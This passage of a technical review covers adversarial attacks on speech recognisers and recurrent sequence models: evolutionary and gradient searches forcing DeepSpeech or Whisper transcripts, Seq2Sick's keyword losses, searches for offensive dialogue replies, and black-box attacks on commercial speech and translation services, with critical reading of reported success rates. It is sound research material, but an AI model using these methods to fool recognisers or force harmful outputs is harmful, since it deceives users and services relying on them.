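The population starts as copies of the original recording, and parents come only from the best-scoring candidates. A child takes about half of its audio values from each parent. Mutation then adds random noise to each value with probability p, after a filter has removed everything below 7 kHz from the noise. The recordings contain nothing above 8 kHz, so the noise stays in the top eighth of their frequency range, where people hear less well.

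The choice of p is awkward. Several changes may help only in combination, and if mutations are rare, one of them is likely to die out before the others appear. If mutations are common, the noise piles up and the search overshoots. Taori and colleagues therefore let the rate depend on recent progress:

p_new = α · p_old + β / |s_now − s_before|

Here s is the best score in a generation, and α and β are constants. For example, with invented values of α = 0.9, β = 0.001 and a current mutation rate of 0.01, the new rate is 0.010 if the best score has just improved by 1, 0.019 if it has improved by 0.1, and 0.109 if it has improved by 0.01. If the best score improves by the same amount d every generation, the rate settles at β/((1 − α)d), so progress that is ten times slower leads to ten times as many mutations.

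Taori and colleagues call this momentum mutation, after the momentum term in gradient descent, because the old rate carries over and one unusual generation can't change it completely. The rule uses the absolute difference in score, so a sharp fall lowers the mutation rate just as a sharp gain does, and it divides by zero if the score hasn't moved. They say the search converges faster with this rule than with a constant rate, but they give no figures for a search without it.

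Random noise works well early on, when many different changes would help. Near the target, only changes in a few places are still needed, and most mutations don't help or undo earlier gains. So once the transcript is within two character edits of the target, the algorithm stops evolving candidates and estimates gradients instead. It changes a single audio value by a small δ, measures the change in CTC loss, and divides by δ. The result shows which way to move that value and roughly how strongly.

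Estimating the gradient for every value in a five-second recording would take 80,000 queries, so the algorithm samples 100 positions at random each time. The final stage of the search therefore uses estimated gradients rather than evolution, and almost every exact match must have gone through it.

### One exact match in three

Taori and colleagues used 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of people reading sentences aloud. For each recording, they chose two random words from the 1,000 most common in English as the target phrase and ran the search for up to 3,000 generations. DeepSpeech transcribed exactly the target phrase for 35% of the recordings, and for 22% it did so within 1,000 generations. The final transcript was 2.3 character edits from the target on average. Since 35 of the 100 transcripts matched the target exactly, the other 65 must have averaged about 3.5 edits.

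Taori and colleagues also report that the transcripts were 89.25% similar to their targets, but this figure makes the attack look more successful than it was. Their formula divides the number of edits by the length of the original transcript rather than the target, and the originals were mostly longer than the two-word targets. If the formula used the target's length, 2.3 edits to a ten-character target would give a similarity of 77%. They argue that a near miss can count as a success because people and machines tolerate typing errors. That depends on the phrase, because "turn on" is only two edits away from "turn off".

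The altered recordings had an average correlation of 94.6% with the originals. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, this means it had about 12% of the speech's power, a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 9 decibels. Taori and colleagues compare this with an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, which used DeepSpeech's true gradients and succeeded every time with a correlation of 99.9%. By the same calculation, its noise had 0.2% of the speech's power. The high-frequency noise may be less noticeable than its power suggests, but Taori and colleagues report no listening test.

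### The earlier attack on single spoken words

The genetic part of the method came from *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018), which attacked a much simpler system, a network that sorts one-second recordings into spoken commands such as "yes", "stop" and "left". Each recording's fitness was the probability the network assigned to the target word. To keep the noise quiet, the attack altered only a random subset of the 16-bit audio values, and only the eight least significant bits of each.

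They took 500 recordings, 50 for each of ten words, and tried to turn each into all nine other words.

| | Spoken commands | DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Convolutional classifier | Recurrent network with text output |
| Audio | One second, one word | A read sentence |
| Target | One of nine other words | Two random common words |
| Attempts | 4,500 | 100 |
| Limit on the search | 500 generations | 3,000 generations |
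| Reached the exact target | 87% | 35% |
| Closeness to the original | 89% of listeners' labels unchanged | 94.6% correlation |

The attack on spoken commands always succeeded when any wrong word counted as a success. Another group repeated the targeted version, which aims for a specific wrong word, for *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018). Of its 1,800 recordings, 1,672 changed the network's answer, but that count includes wrong words other than the target.

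The 87% and 35% results don't establish that recurrent networks are harder to fool, or that sentences are harder to force than labels, because the two experiments differ in almost everything. The command classifier has no recurrent state and a smaller output space than DeepSpeech, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of recurrence from the effect of the larger output space. It is still plausible that sentences are harder to force, since a list of 1,000 words gives 999,000 ordered pairs of different words, and DeepSpeech can output many other strings.

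Longer audio could help or hurt the attacker. A five-second recording has five times as many values to alter as a one-second recording, but to turn a whole sentence into a two-word transcript, the noise has to suppress most of the speech as well as produce the new words.

The figures for closeness are not comparable either, although Taori and colleagues put them in one row of a table. The 89% is how often 23 listeners, labelling 1,500 altered recordings, chose the original word. They chose the attacker's word 0.6% of the time and something else otherwise. The 94.6% is a correlation, so it does not mean that more people would hear the original words.

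### What the attacker has to see

The attack by Taori and colleagues uses the CTC loss, which requires the network's scores for every symbol in every frame. That makes it a score-based attack, although they introduce their attacker as someone with access only to a service that returns text. Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, call it "a grey-box attack at best", which seems fair.

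Khare and colleagues used only the recogniser's transcript. They gave each candidate two scores, the edit distance between transcripts and the acoustic distance from the original recording. They selected on these scores with either a simple multi-objective genetic algorithm or NSGA-2, which Mathai and colleagues later used for text. When any wrong transcript would do, the average number of word errors on DeepSpeech rose from 0.5 to 5.4 with the simple algorithm and to 3.7 with NSGA-2. In one case, "the one you are blocking" became "the money of locking". When they chose a target transcript, DeepSpeech's output differed from it by an average of 2.1 word errors with the simple algorithm and 1.5 with NSGA-2. The transcript can therefore guide a search to some extent, but Khare and colleagues began with noise across the whole recording, and their results fall well short of reliable control of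 the output.

Khare and colleagues also ran the attack by Taori and colleagues on their own recordings and targets, and the final transcripts were 5.0 word errors from the targets on average. The original sentences were five or six words from their targets, so the attack had hardly worked. This is weak evidence against the attack, since many of the targets were longer than two words and Khare and colleagues don't say how many generations they allowed.

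A later attack, described in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), did far better using only the recogniser's transcript. It started from synthetic speech of the target phrase and gradually moved it towards the original recording. Candidates closer to the original were fitter, and any that no longer produced the target transcript were rejected. The label-only attack on text by Maheshwary and colleagues works in much the same way.

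Zheng and colleagues searched with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes and adapts their size and direction to what has worked before. A recording has too many values for this to work on all of them at once, so they divided the values into groups and improved one group at a time. With ten voice commands as targets, they report 100% success on services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, with about 30,000 queries per recording and an average signal-to-noise ratio of 14 decibels. They estimate that the attack by Taori and colleagues takes about 300,000 queries.

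They also report 100% success on DeepSpeech. The targets differed, but given this result, the 35% probably reflects the search and where it started rather than how robust DeepSpeech was.

### Attacks on current recognisers

Most newer recognisers use transformers instead of LSTMs. The best-known is OpenAI's Whisper, an encoder-decoder trained on 680,000 hours of audio, which generates its transcript token by token and does not use the CTC loss. In all the 2025 and 2026 tests described here, an attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong enough, and it does not have to produce a chosen phrase, so the high success rates are not comparable with the 35%.

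The study closest to the 2018 work is *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, in which Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) used an evolutionary search to attack Whisper tiny, the smallest version of Whisper. The search used only the model's transcripts. A speech synthesiser represents each sentence as one vector per phoneme. For each phoneme, the search evolves a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far its vector moves towards random noise. The synthesiser then turns the altered vectors into speech. For comparison, they ran the same search on the sound wave itself, mixing it with noise, and also tried PGD, a standard attack that uses the network's gradients. Ten listeners rated a sample of the results from 1 to 5.

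| Method | Transcript changed | Sound quality | Sense of the content | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered synthetic speech | – | 4.92 | 4.01 | – |
| Evolution on phoneme vectors | 98% | 4.81 | 3.86 | 5,067 |
| Evolution on the sound wave | 99% | 1.24 | 1.33 | 7,039 |
| PGD, with gradients | 100% | 3.73 | 3.98 | 200 |

The search on the sound wave succeeded only by badly degrading the audio. As in the attacks on text, what the attacker could edit mattered much more than how the attacker searched. Two things weaken the 98% result. Any change to the transcript counts as a success, even "hikes" becoming "Heiks". Also, the listeners rated how clear and coherent the speech was but did not write down what they heard, so when Whisper transcribed "a pound of sugar" as "a town of Shubber", the altered phonemes may really have sounded like that.

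An attacker can also avoid querying the target recogniser by building the attack on a different one. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) found that such an attack may have little effect on the target. The paper tested noise with 1% of the speech's power, made to disrupt Wav2Vec 2.0, a transformer trained with the CTC loss. On HuBERT, a similar network, the noise raised the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript) from about 2% to an average of 11.3%. On Whisper-small, the rate was 4.4%, only slightly above the 4% for clean speech, and three variants of the attack did no better.

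Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder works partly as a language model, so the surrounding words can override a corrupted sound. If so, the protection comes from knowledge of which transcripts are likely. This would not be an example of the 2014 suggestion, which is about how likely the input is. Xie and colleagues also offer other explanations, including Whisper's different audio features, but did not test the explanations separately.

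Attacks developed on other recognisers can still fool Whisper, however. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained an attack on DeepSpeech 2, a recurrent CTC recogniser, without querying the systems they tested it on. They passed speech through a synthesiser and altered the synthesiser's internal representation of it. At least half the characters were wrong in 85% of transcripts from Whisper-large-v3, 91% from Google's service and 78% from Amazon's. The outcomes probably differ because Jin and colleagues resynthesised the whole recording, whereas Xie and colleagues added faint noise to three seconds of it. *IO-RAE* (2026) reports success on all 50 recordings tested against Google's service.

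Resynthesis also gets past defences that weaken attacks using added noise. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built attacks on the ordinary Whisper-small and tried them on versions trained on adversarial audio. For the strongest attack that added noise to the sound wave, the word error rate fell from 79% on the ordinary network to 30% on one of the defended versions. For an attack that altered speech features and rebuilt the audio from them, it fell only from 75% to 71%. This second attack also transferred from Whisper to the CTC networks, causing error rates of 40% on HuBERT and 42% on Wav2Vec 2.0, so the barrier that Xie and colleagues found does not hold for every kind of edit.

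## Attacks on recurrent translation, summarisation and dialogue models

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) attacked recurrent translators and summarisers and concluded that such networks are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers, because the input is discrete and the number of possible outputs is almost infinite. An attacker can't alter words by tiny amounts, as with a recording. A translator also outputs a whole sentence, whereas an attacker only has to flip one label to fool a film-review classifier.

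Both networks were LSTM encoder-decoders with attention. Attention computes a new weighted average of the encoder's hidden states for each output word, so the decoder can draw on different parts of the source. One network turned news sentences into headline-like summaries, and the other translated short English sentences into German. The attack uses gradients, so an attacker needs a copy of the network.

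### Two losses for a generated sentence

One goal of the attack is to change the output at every position. Let zₜ(w) be the score that the network gives word w at output position t, before the softmax, and let sₜ be the word at that position in the original output. The attack minimises

L = Σₜ max{ −ε, zₜ(sₜ) − max_{w≠sₜ} zₜ(w) }

The difference is the original word's lead over its best rival. Suppose ε is 0 and the original word leads by 2.0 at one position and trails by 0.5 at another. The two terms are 2.0 and 0, so the search works only on the first position, where the original word still leads. With a larger ε, the search continues until the rival leads by ε.

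Cheng and colleagues describe this goal as an output that shares no words with the original, but their loss and success test compare only words at the same position. The original output shifted by one place would therefore pass. One attack they count as successful changed "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which repeats three of the original words.

The other goal is to make chosen keywords k₁, k₂ and so on appear anywhere in the output:

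L = Σᵢ minₜ max{ −ε, max_{w≠kᵢ} zₜ(w) − zₜ(kᵢ) }

Here the difference is the gap between the keyword's score and the highest score of any other word, and the minimum selects the position where that gap is smallest. If the gaps for "arrest" at three positions are 4.0, 0.8 and 3.5, the loss is 0.8 and the search concentrates on the second position.

Two keywords may both come close to being the top word at the same position, where only one can appear. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues set the loss to infinity at any position where a keyword is already the top word, which pushes the remaining keywords to other positions. As written, their formula also blocks the keyword already there. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used a similar mask that exempts that keyword in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, an earlier attack on image captioning by largely the same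 team.

### Keeping the input in real words

Gradient descent on embeddings ends at points that don't correspond to any word. The simplest fix is to swap each point for the nearest real word after the search finishes. Cheng and colleagues tried this with keywords on 100 texts, and it failed every time because the nearest real word could be far from the point the search had found.

Seq2Sick returns to real words after every step instead. Write xᵢ for the embedding of the ith source word, δᵢ for the change to it, and W for the set of all word embeddings. The attack minimises

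L(x + δ) + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ min_{w∈W} ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖

under the condition that every xᵢ + δᵢ is in W.

The λ₁ term, called a group lasso, keeps the number of changed words small. It adds up the lengths of the changes to each word. A more common penalty adds up the squared lengths, which favours small changes to many words. With squared lengths, the penalty is 16 for a change of length 4 to one word, but only 4 for changes of length 1 to four words. With the group lasso, it is 4 in both cases. The group lasso's update also shortens every change by a fixed amount and sets any change shorter than that to zero, which leaves most words as they were. The λ₂ term steers the search away from regions with few real words.

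### Success rates

Cheng and colleagues attacked summaries of texts from three news collections and translations of 500 sentences. The keywords were random words from the output vocabulary, excluding very common ones such as "the". The table gives the success rate for each goal and, in brackets, the average number of source words changed.

| Source texts (average length) | Every position changed | One keyword | Two keywords | Three keywords |
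|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Gigaword (30.1 words) | 86.0% (2.17) | 99.8% (2.04) | 96.5% (4.96) | 43.0% (8.86) |
| Summaries, DUC2003 (35.5 words) | 85.2% (2.90) | 99.6% (2.25) | 87.6% (5.57) | 38.3% (9.35) |
| Summaries, DUC2004 (35.6 words) | 84.2% (2.50) | 99.6% (2.21) | 87.8% (5.1) | 37.4% (9.3) |
| Translation (11.5 words) | 89.4% (3.5) | 100.0% (1.8) | 91.0% (4.0) | 69.6% (5.3) |

The abstract reports high success rates from changing fewer than three words, which holds for forcing a single keyword into the output and for changing every position in a summary. Forcing in two keywords required changing four to six words, and forcing three into a translation required changing nearly half the input sentence.

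The one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate on a transformer than on the recurrent networks, and its altered sources differed more from the originals. So the recurrent networks were easier to fool, at least with this attack.

### Whether the output was wrong

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a stricter standard for untargeted attacks, under which the edit should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. Several examples in Cheng and colleagues' paper would fail this standard.

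In one example, the source text is a report that Slobodan Milosevic has ordered most army units back to barracks and may well avoid an attack by NATO. Replacing "ordered" with "jean-sebastien" changes the summary from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". The new summary differs from the original at every word position, but it is still a reasonable account of the source.

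The keyword examples have the opposite problem, because the edits change what the correct output is. The attack got "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages in North Korea by changing "korea" to "detectives" and "entering" to "apprehended", so "police arrest" correctly paraphrases the edited text. For the German keywords "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"), the attack put "dog" into the English source, and "Hund" is the correct translation.

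Cheng and colleagues noticed that the inserted words tend to occur with the keywords in the training data. They took this as a sign that the network had learned the association but attended to the wrong place. A high keyword success rate therefore also partly reflects how well the network translates or summarises the inserted words.

Cheng and colleagues checked whether meaning was preserved by running 500 altered news sentences through a sentiment classifier, whose output changed for only 2.2% of them. This is a weak test for news, since replacing "asia" with "lynn" changes the subject of a sentence without making it more positive or negative. They also measured perplexity, which rose on DUC2003 from 102 for the original texts to 114 when the goal was to change every position, 160 for one keyword and 352 for two. The more than threefold rise for two keywords means that those texts are much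 less natural than the originals, although Cheng and colleagues say that the examples keep their syntactic structure.

### Any change or an exact sentence

How robust a generator appears depends heavily on what counts as a successful attack. If an output has 20 tokens and a random edit to the source flips each token independently with probability 2%, the output changes with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%. A classifier that flipped its only label on 2% of such edits would look far more robust, even though its label is as fragile as each of the generator's tokens.

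The same generator seems almost impossible to fool under a strict test. If the attacker wants one exact 20-token sentence, and each of its tokens has probability 0.1 given the ones before it, the network will generate that sentence with probability 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. If the attack must instead change all 20 tokens, and each flips independently with probability 0.02, it will succeed with probability 0.02²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴.

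Real tokens aren't independent, since one early change can alter everything the decoder generates after it or shift the rest of the sentence by one position. This helps explain how Seq2Sick could change every position in more than 84% of outputs. Cheng and colleagues left out the loosest test, which counts any change to the output as a success, because their attack easily passes it 100% of the time.

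The 10⁻²⁰ is also the chance of the sentence before any search. If a search raises the probability of each target token from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of the whole sentence rises to 0.9²⁰ = 12%. Many translators use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. They output the target with certainty once each of its tokens is the most probable at its position, even if some have a probability of only 0.1. The difficulty of forcing a particular sentence therefore depends much more on whether edits to the input can gradually raise its probability than on how many sentences are possible.

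### Searching for unacceptable replies

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, tested whether any input would make a dialogue network produce a whole target sentence that no assistant should say. The input did not have to resemble a real one, so it was closer to a fooling input than to a perturbed one.

He and Glass trained LSTM encoder-decoders on three collections of dialogue, Ubuntu (technical-support chats), Switchboard (telephone conversations on set topics) and OpenSubtitles (film dialogue). Speakers in the first two are mostly friendly, while the films contain plenty of abuse. For each collection, they trained one network with attention and one whose decoder received only the encoder's last hidden state.

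The main target list had 1,000 unacceptable replies. He and Glass wrote 200 short insults, threats, commands and refusals to help, then added simple variations, such as an opening "oh" or "well". A control list contained replies the network had produced on test data, so the search should be able to recover them. A third list contained 500 random strings of common words.

The search starts from a random sentence and works on one word at a time:

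1. Use the gradient to rank every word in the vocabulary by how much it seems likely to help at this position.
2. Put each of the top 100 words into the sentence, run the network, and keep whichever gives the lowest loss.
3. Move to the next position. After the last one, start another sweep, and stop when a whole sweep brings no improvement or after 50 sweeps.

For a 15-word input, one sweep takes 1,500 runs of the network. He and Glass repeated the search from ten random starts. The loss is the target's average negative log-probability per word, excluding words that already meet the requirement.

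He and Glass defined three kinds of hit:

- A greedy hit means that the network outputs exactly the target under greedy decoding.
- An average hit means that the target's average log-probability per word exceeds a threshold, which is the network's average on real replies in the test data.
- A minimum hit means that every single word of the target exceeds that threshold.

The average and minimum hits also have a stricter version, in which the input must be likely. A separate LSTM language model must give the input a higher average log-probability per word than it gives real test sentences on average. The search for these hits starts from a sentence generated by the language model. It also adds the input's average negative log-probability per word to the loss, which penalises unlikely inputs.

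These are the hit rates for unacceptable replies on the networks with attention:

| Dialogue data | Greedy, any input | Average, any input | Average, likely input | Minimum, any input | Minimum, likely input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0% | 57.7% | 49.2% | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| Switchboard | 0% | 20.8% | 19.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.6% | 73.5% | 60.8% | 29.4% | 9.8% |

The networks without attention had rates at most four points lower. No network produced a hit of any kind on the random strings.

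A reply can count as an average hit even if a user is very unlikely to see it. On Ubuntu, the threshold for the network without attention was −3.95, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.9% per word. A target of four words and an end marker can therefore pass even if the network's probability of producing it is only 0.019⁵, or roughly one in 400 million. Real replies of that length are about equally rare, because so many replies are possible. He and Glass showed that some inputs make an unacceptable reply as probable, per word, as a typical real one. This is worrying in a network trained on polite conversation, but it falls far short of control over the output.

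The hit rate also depends heavily on the threshold. When He and Glass placed no constraint on the input, halving the required probability per word raised the average-hit rate on Switchboard from 20.8% to 45%.

Requiring the input to be likely removed few of the average hits, but it removed two thirds of the minimum hits on OpenSubtitles. The argument for joint models relies on this kind of check on p(x). A likely input can still be strange. One that passed on Switchboard starts by repeating "i" five times, perhaps because transcripts of telephone calls are full of such stammering.

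More than 70% of the Ubuntu targets with a minimum hit from a likely input appeared nowhere in the training text, even as part of a longer sentence, so the network wasn't simply repeating its training data. He and Glass explain this with the example of threats to kill, since people on a support forum constantly discuss killing processes. Training never teaches the network what not to say, and it generalises from harmless uses of a word to harmful ones.

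The search found no greedy hits on Ubuntu or Switchboard, either because no such inputs exist or because it missed them. To check, He and Glass built a toy network that reads the letters of one word and predicts the letters of the next. They report trying every six-character input from a 33-character vocabulary, and none produced any of 500 malicious strings. But the two versions of the toy network also failed to produce 78% and 91% of the ordinary words they had trained on, so their failure to produce 500 unusual strings is not much evidence of robustness.

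### Separating the input from the output

Cheng and colleagues compare image classifiers with text generators, which differ in both their inputs and their outputs. An image classifier has a continuous input and a short list of possible outputs, whereas a text generator has a discrete input and a vast number of possible outputs. To test whether generating a sentence protects a network, one should compare a text generator with a text classifier, or an image captioner with an image classifier.

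| | Output is a label | Output is a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Image input | Chosen label: 100% | Exact chosen caption: 95.8% |
| Text input | Wrong label: 97–100%, with 13–15% of words changed | One keyword: 99.6–100%, with 6–16% of words changed; three keywords: 37–70%, with 26–46% changed |

A vast output space did very little to protect the image captioner that Chen and colleagues attacked. It used a convolutional network to encode the picture and an LSTM to write the caption. They altered 1,000 photographs slightly and got the exact target caption for 95.8% of them, so a picture of a stop sign could produce a caption about a teddy bear on a bed. In the failures, the caption was usually close to the target. When the target was three keywords instead of a full caption, they succeeded 96% of the time.

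The targets were favourable, though. Chen and colleagues used captions the network had produced for other pictures, because they wanted targets it could generate. Their three keywords also came from a single caption and so fitted together, while Cheng and colleagues chose theirs at random. That may explain some of the gap between 96% and about 40%.

Chen and colleagues argue that captioners are inherently harder to attack than classifiers. They altered photographs to fool only the convolutional classifier, succeeded every time, and then gave the photographs to the captioner. Its caption mentioned the target object, or a broader category that includes it, in at most 34.5% of cases. These results show that an attacker should target the whole network. But the attacks never used the captioner's output, so their low success rate is weak evidence of how well it would resist an attack that did.

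For text, the figures for classifiers come from LSTMs that label film reviews. The gradient attack by Papernot and colleagues is the closer match to Seq2Sick. It fooled the network on every training review by changing about 13% of the words on average. Forcing one keyword into a summary was no harder by these measures, and required changing a smaller share of the words. However, a long review contains many clues to its sentiment, while a summary may depend on two or three words. A controlled comparison would use the same encoder, training text and permitted edits for a classifier and a generator, which none of these experiments did.

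He and Glass come closest to isolating the effect of discrete input, because they attacked the same Ubuntu network with both continuous and discrete inputs. When they let the input embeddings take any value, greedy decoding produced 95% of the replies on the control list. A version that pushed the input towards single words during the search reached 63.4% of the targets before they rounded the input to real words, and none afterwards. Rounding changed each embedding only slightly, but the differences built up in the encoder's hidden state from one word to the next. The word-by-word search, which uses only real words, recovered 82.8%.

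Every reply on the control list came from a real input, so some input that produces it must exist. The search failed to find one for 17.2% of the replies. In this experiment, discrete input made the attack harder but did not make the network more robust.

An attack's success also depends on how readily the network generates the target output, which fits the failures on random strings. With unrestricted embeddings, the same network could be made to produce 95% of its own ordinary replies but only 7.2% of the unacceptable ones. The size of the output space doesn't explain this difference, because both kinds of reply came from the same space of possible sentences. Cheng and colleagues are probably right that some sentences are impossible to force out of a generator, but that supports a narrower claim than theirs: recurrent generators resist attacks that require an exact, unnatural output, but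 not attacks that only have to insert a word or spoil the output.

### One changed word and a language model's perplexity

In *RNN-Test*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) changed one word in each of 25 test sentences to attack a two-layer LSTM that predicts the next word of English text. They measured the damage by perplexity because a language model has neither a correct label nor a reference translation.

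Their attack targets the network's internal states instead of its output. In an LSTM, the new hidden state hₜ normally rises with the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ and the memory cell cₜ. The attack moves a word's embedding along the gradient of hₜ₋₁ + cₜ − hₜ, summed over the layers, to push the states against this relationship. A second term in the objective raises parts of the state that the test inputs have rarely activated. The attack keeps moving the embedding until the nearest real word differs from the original, then substitutes that word.

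The original sentences had a perplexity of 150. Substituting a random word raised it to 230, an adapted fast gradient sign method to 240, and RNN-Test to 285. Random replacement caused about 59% as much of an increase as RNN-Test.

A higher perplexity is also not necessarily a mistake. In one example, "no it was n't black Monday" becomes "no it was n't black $", and the perplexity rises from 260 to 514. Any good language model should assign the altered text a lower probability and predict what follows less accurately. The result shows that one word can greatly disturb a recurrent language model's predictions, but not that the model was fooled into treating nonsense as ordinary text.

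The same problem affects the RNN-Test results on a recurrent encoder-decoder that corrects spelling, where any drop in performance counted as a success. Changing a random character succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the better version of RNN-Test. With such a loose criterion, a success rate is weak evidence that an attack is effective unless it is far above the rate for random edits.

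### What a search without gradients would need

Seq2Sick uses one backward pass through the network to find how to adjust every source word, which a black-box search would have to learn from queries. With a 30-word source and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 900,000 possible single-word substitutions, far too many to try at each step. Considering only eight near-synonyms per word, as the genetic algorithm for film reviews did, reduces the number to 240.

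The losses carry over more easily. An attacker who sees the full distribution over output tokens can compute both of Seq2Sick's losses exactly and use them as fitness. This is possible because the softmax divides every word's exponentiated score by the same sum, so the difference between two words' scores before the softmax equals the difference between their log-probabilities. The search by He and Glass needs even less change. It already chooses between words by running the network, and uses gradients only to list 100 candidates. A synonym table or a language model could supply that list instead, though it would probably be a worse one.

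If the service returns only finished text, the attacker needs another measure of progress. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, rewarding edits that lower a score such as BLEU. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. They report successful attacks on a recurrent translator and a transformer.

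An attacker can also use gradients from a different translator. *TransFool* (2023) does this and queries the target only to compute BLEU, which it uses to decide when to stop. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) describes an attack that uses a substitute translator to learn a probability for each possible word, then draws 100 candidate sentences and tests them on the target. This took about 20 seconds per attack and worked almost as well as using the target's own gradients. It also outperformed Seq2Sick when Seq2Sick's examples were built on the same substitute.

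In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023) used an optimiser to search for nonsensical inputs to online translators between Russian and English, including those of Google, DeepL and Yandex. The search used neither gradients nor synonyms. Some inputs produced wrong or offensive translations, so real services were vulnerable to fooling inputs as well as to small edits.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) applies a software-testing method to an LSTM trained to continue text by Shakespeare. Of the methods in this group, it is the most similar to evolutionary search. It keeps a collection of prompts and mutates them by deleting, adding or replacing one character at random. A mutated prompt joins the collection if it puts the LSTM into a hidden state far enough from all those seen before. The method therefore selects prompts for novelty and does not measure how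 close they have come to the desired output.

Odena and Goodfellow tried to make the LSTM generate forbidden words from a list of ten. They reset the random seed before each continuation, so that any change in the output had to come from the prompt. In 24 hours, their method produced six of the ten words, while random search produced one. Each method was run only once. Their method reads the hidden state, which requires access to the network's internals, but they mention that tracking only the scores before the softmax often works well. An attacker who can see those scores could then use the method.

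## How methods for attacking classifiers carry over to generators

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues adapted a gradient attack on image classifiers to two recurrent networks. One is the LSTM that labels film reviews, and the other reads a sequence of numbers and outputs another sequence. The underlying calculation was the same for both, but the sequence output required a new goal and a new rule for choosing which inputs to alter.

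### Unfolding a recurrent network

The method needs the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how strongly each input affects each output. In a feed-forward network, the chain rule gives these derivatives one layer at a time. The chain rule doesn't apply directly to a recurrent network, because each hidden state feeds into the next and forms a loop.

Papernot and colleagues removed the loop by writing out a copy of the network for every step of the input. After three steps, the hidden state is

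h₃ = φ(W x₃ + U φ(W x₂ + U φ(W x₁ + U h₀ + b) + b) + b)

This is a feed-forward network with three layers, except that the layers share their weights and each receives a new input. If the output at step j is yⱼ = V hⱼ + c, then for any input step i up to j the chain rule gives

∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ = V · (φ′ⱼ U) · … · (φ′ᵢ₊₁ U) · φ′ᵢ W

where φ′ₜ is the derivative of φ at step t. Inputs after step j cannot affect yⱼ, so their derivatives are zero.

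Suppose every quantity is a single number, with W = V = 1 and U = 0.5, and φ′ is close to 1, as it is for the hyperbolic tangent near zero. The Jacobian for four steps is then:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An attacker who wants to raise y₂ by 0.2 can raise x₂ by 0.2, but this also raises y₃ by 0.1 and y₄ by 0.05. Lowering x₃ by 0.1 cancels both side effects. Papernot and colleagues used a simpler rule of altering the inputs that have a large derivative for the chosen output and small derivatives for the others. A classifier with two labels does not need such a rule, because lowering one label's probability always raises the other's.

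The film-review attack flipped the label of every training review, but the LSTM it targeted was easy to attack. The model had overfitted badly, labelling 100% of those reviews correctly but only 78% of its test reviews.

For the sequence experiment, they trained a small network on 100 pairs of artificial input and output sequences. Each sequence had ten steps, with five numbers per step in the input and three in the output. Some outputs depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. In their example, they changed one output number at step 5 and another at step 8, mainly by altering one input number at step 4 and one at step 6. They give no success rate.

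The example shows that an attacker can use gradients to target single steps of a recurrent network's output, but a translator is harder to attack. The network in the example outputs continuous numbers and doesn't take its own output as input. A translator takes the words it has already produced as input, and a small change to its word scores doesn't affect the text until a different word scores highest. Cheng and colleagues later avoided this difficulty in Seq2Sick by calculating their losses from the scores instead of the words.

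### The four parts of an attack

We can divide an attack into the edits it allows, the fitness score it tries to raise, the search method it uses, and the test for success.

| Part | Against a classifier | Against a generator | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed edits | Synonyms, added noise, odd characters | The same | Yes, but harmless edits are rarer |
| Search | Greedy, genetic, gradient-guided | The same | Yes, but each query takes longer |
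| Fitness | Probability of the wrong label | Probability of a target text, distance from the old output, running time | No |
| Success test | The label is wrong, or is the chosen one | An exact sentence, a keyword, a fall in quality, a delay | No |

The code of TextAttack, a library of attacks on text models, has almost the same structure. One of its attacks, which adds invisible or look-alike characters, works on both classifiers and translators. The library offers the same four kinds of edit and the same evolutionary search for every task, with 32 candidates and 10 generations by default. Only the "goal function", which combines fitness with the success test, depends on the task. It can be the probability of a chosen label for a classifier, or a falling BLEU score for a translator, in which case the user must also decide how low BLEU must fall for the attack to succeed.

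The edits allowed in attacks on classifiers can also be applied to a generator's input, but they may no longer be fair. An edit is fair if it leaves the correct output unchanged. Replacing "Paris" with "London" in a film review usually preserves the sentiment but changes the correct translation. A list of substitutes that is strict enough for attacking a sentiment classifier can therefore be much too loose for attacking a translator, and the attacker has to tighten it or find another kind of edit.

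### One search for labels and translations

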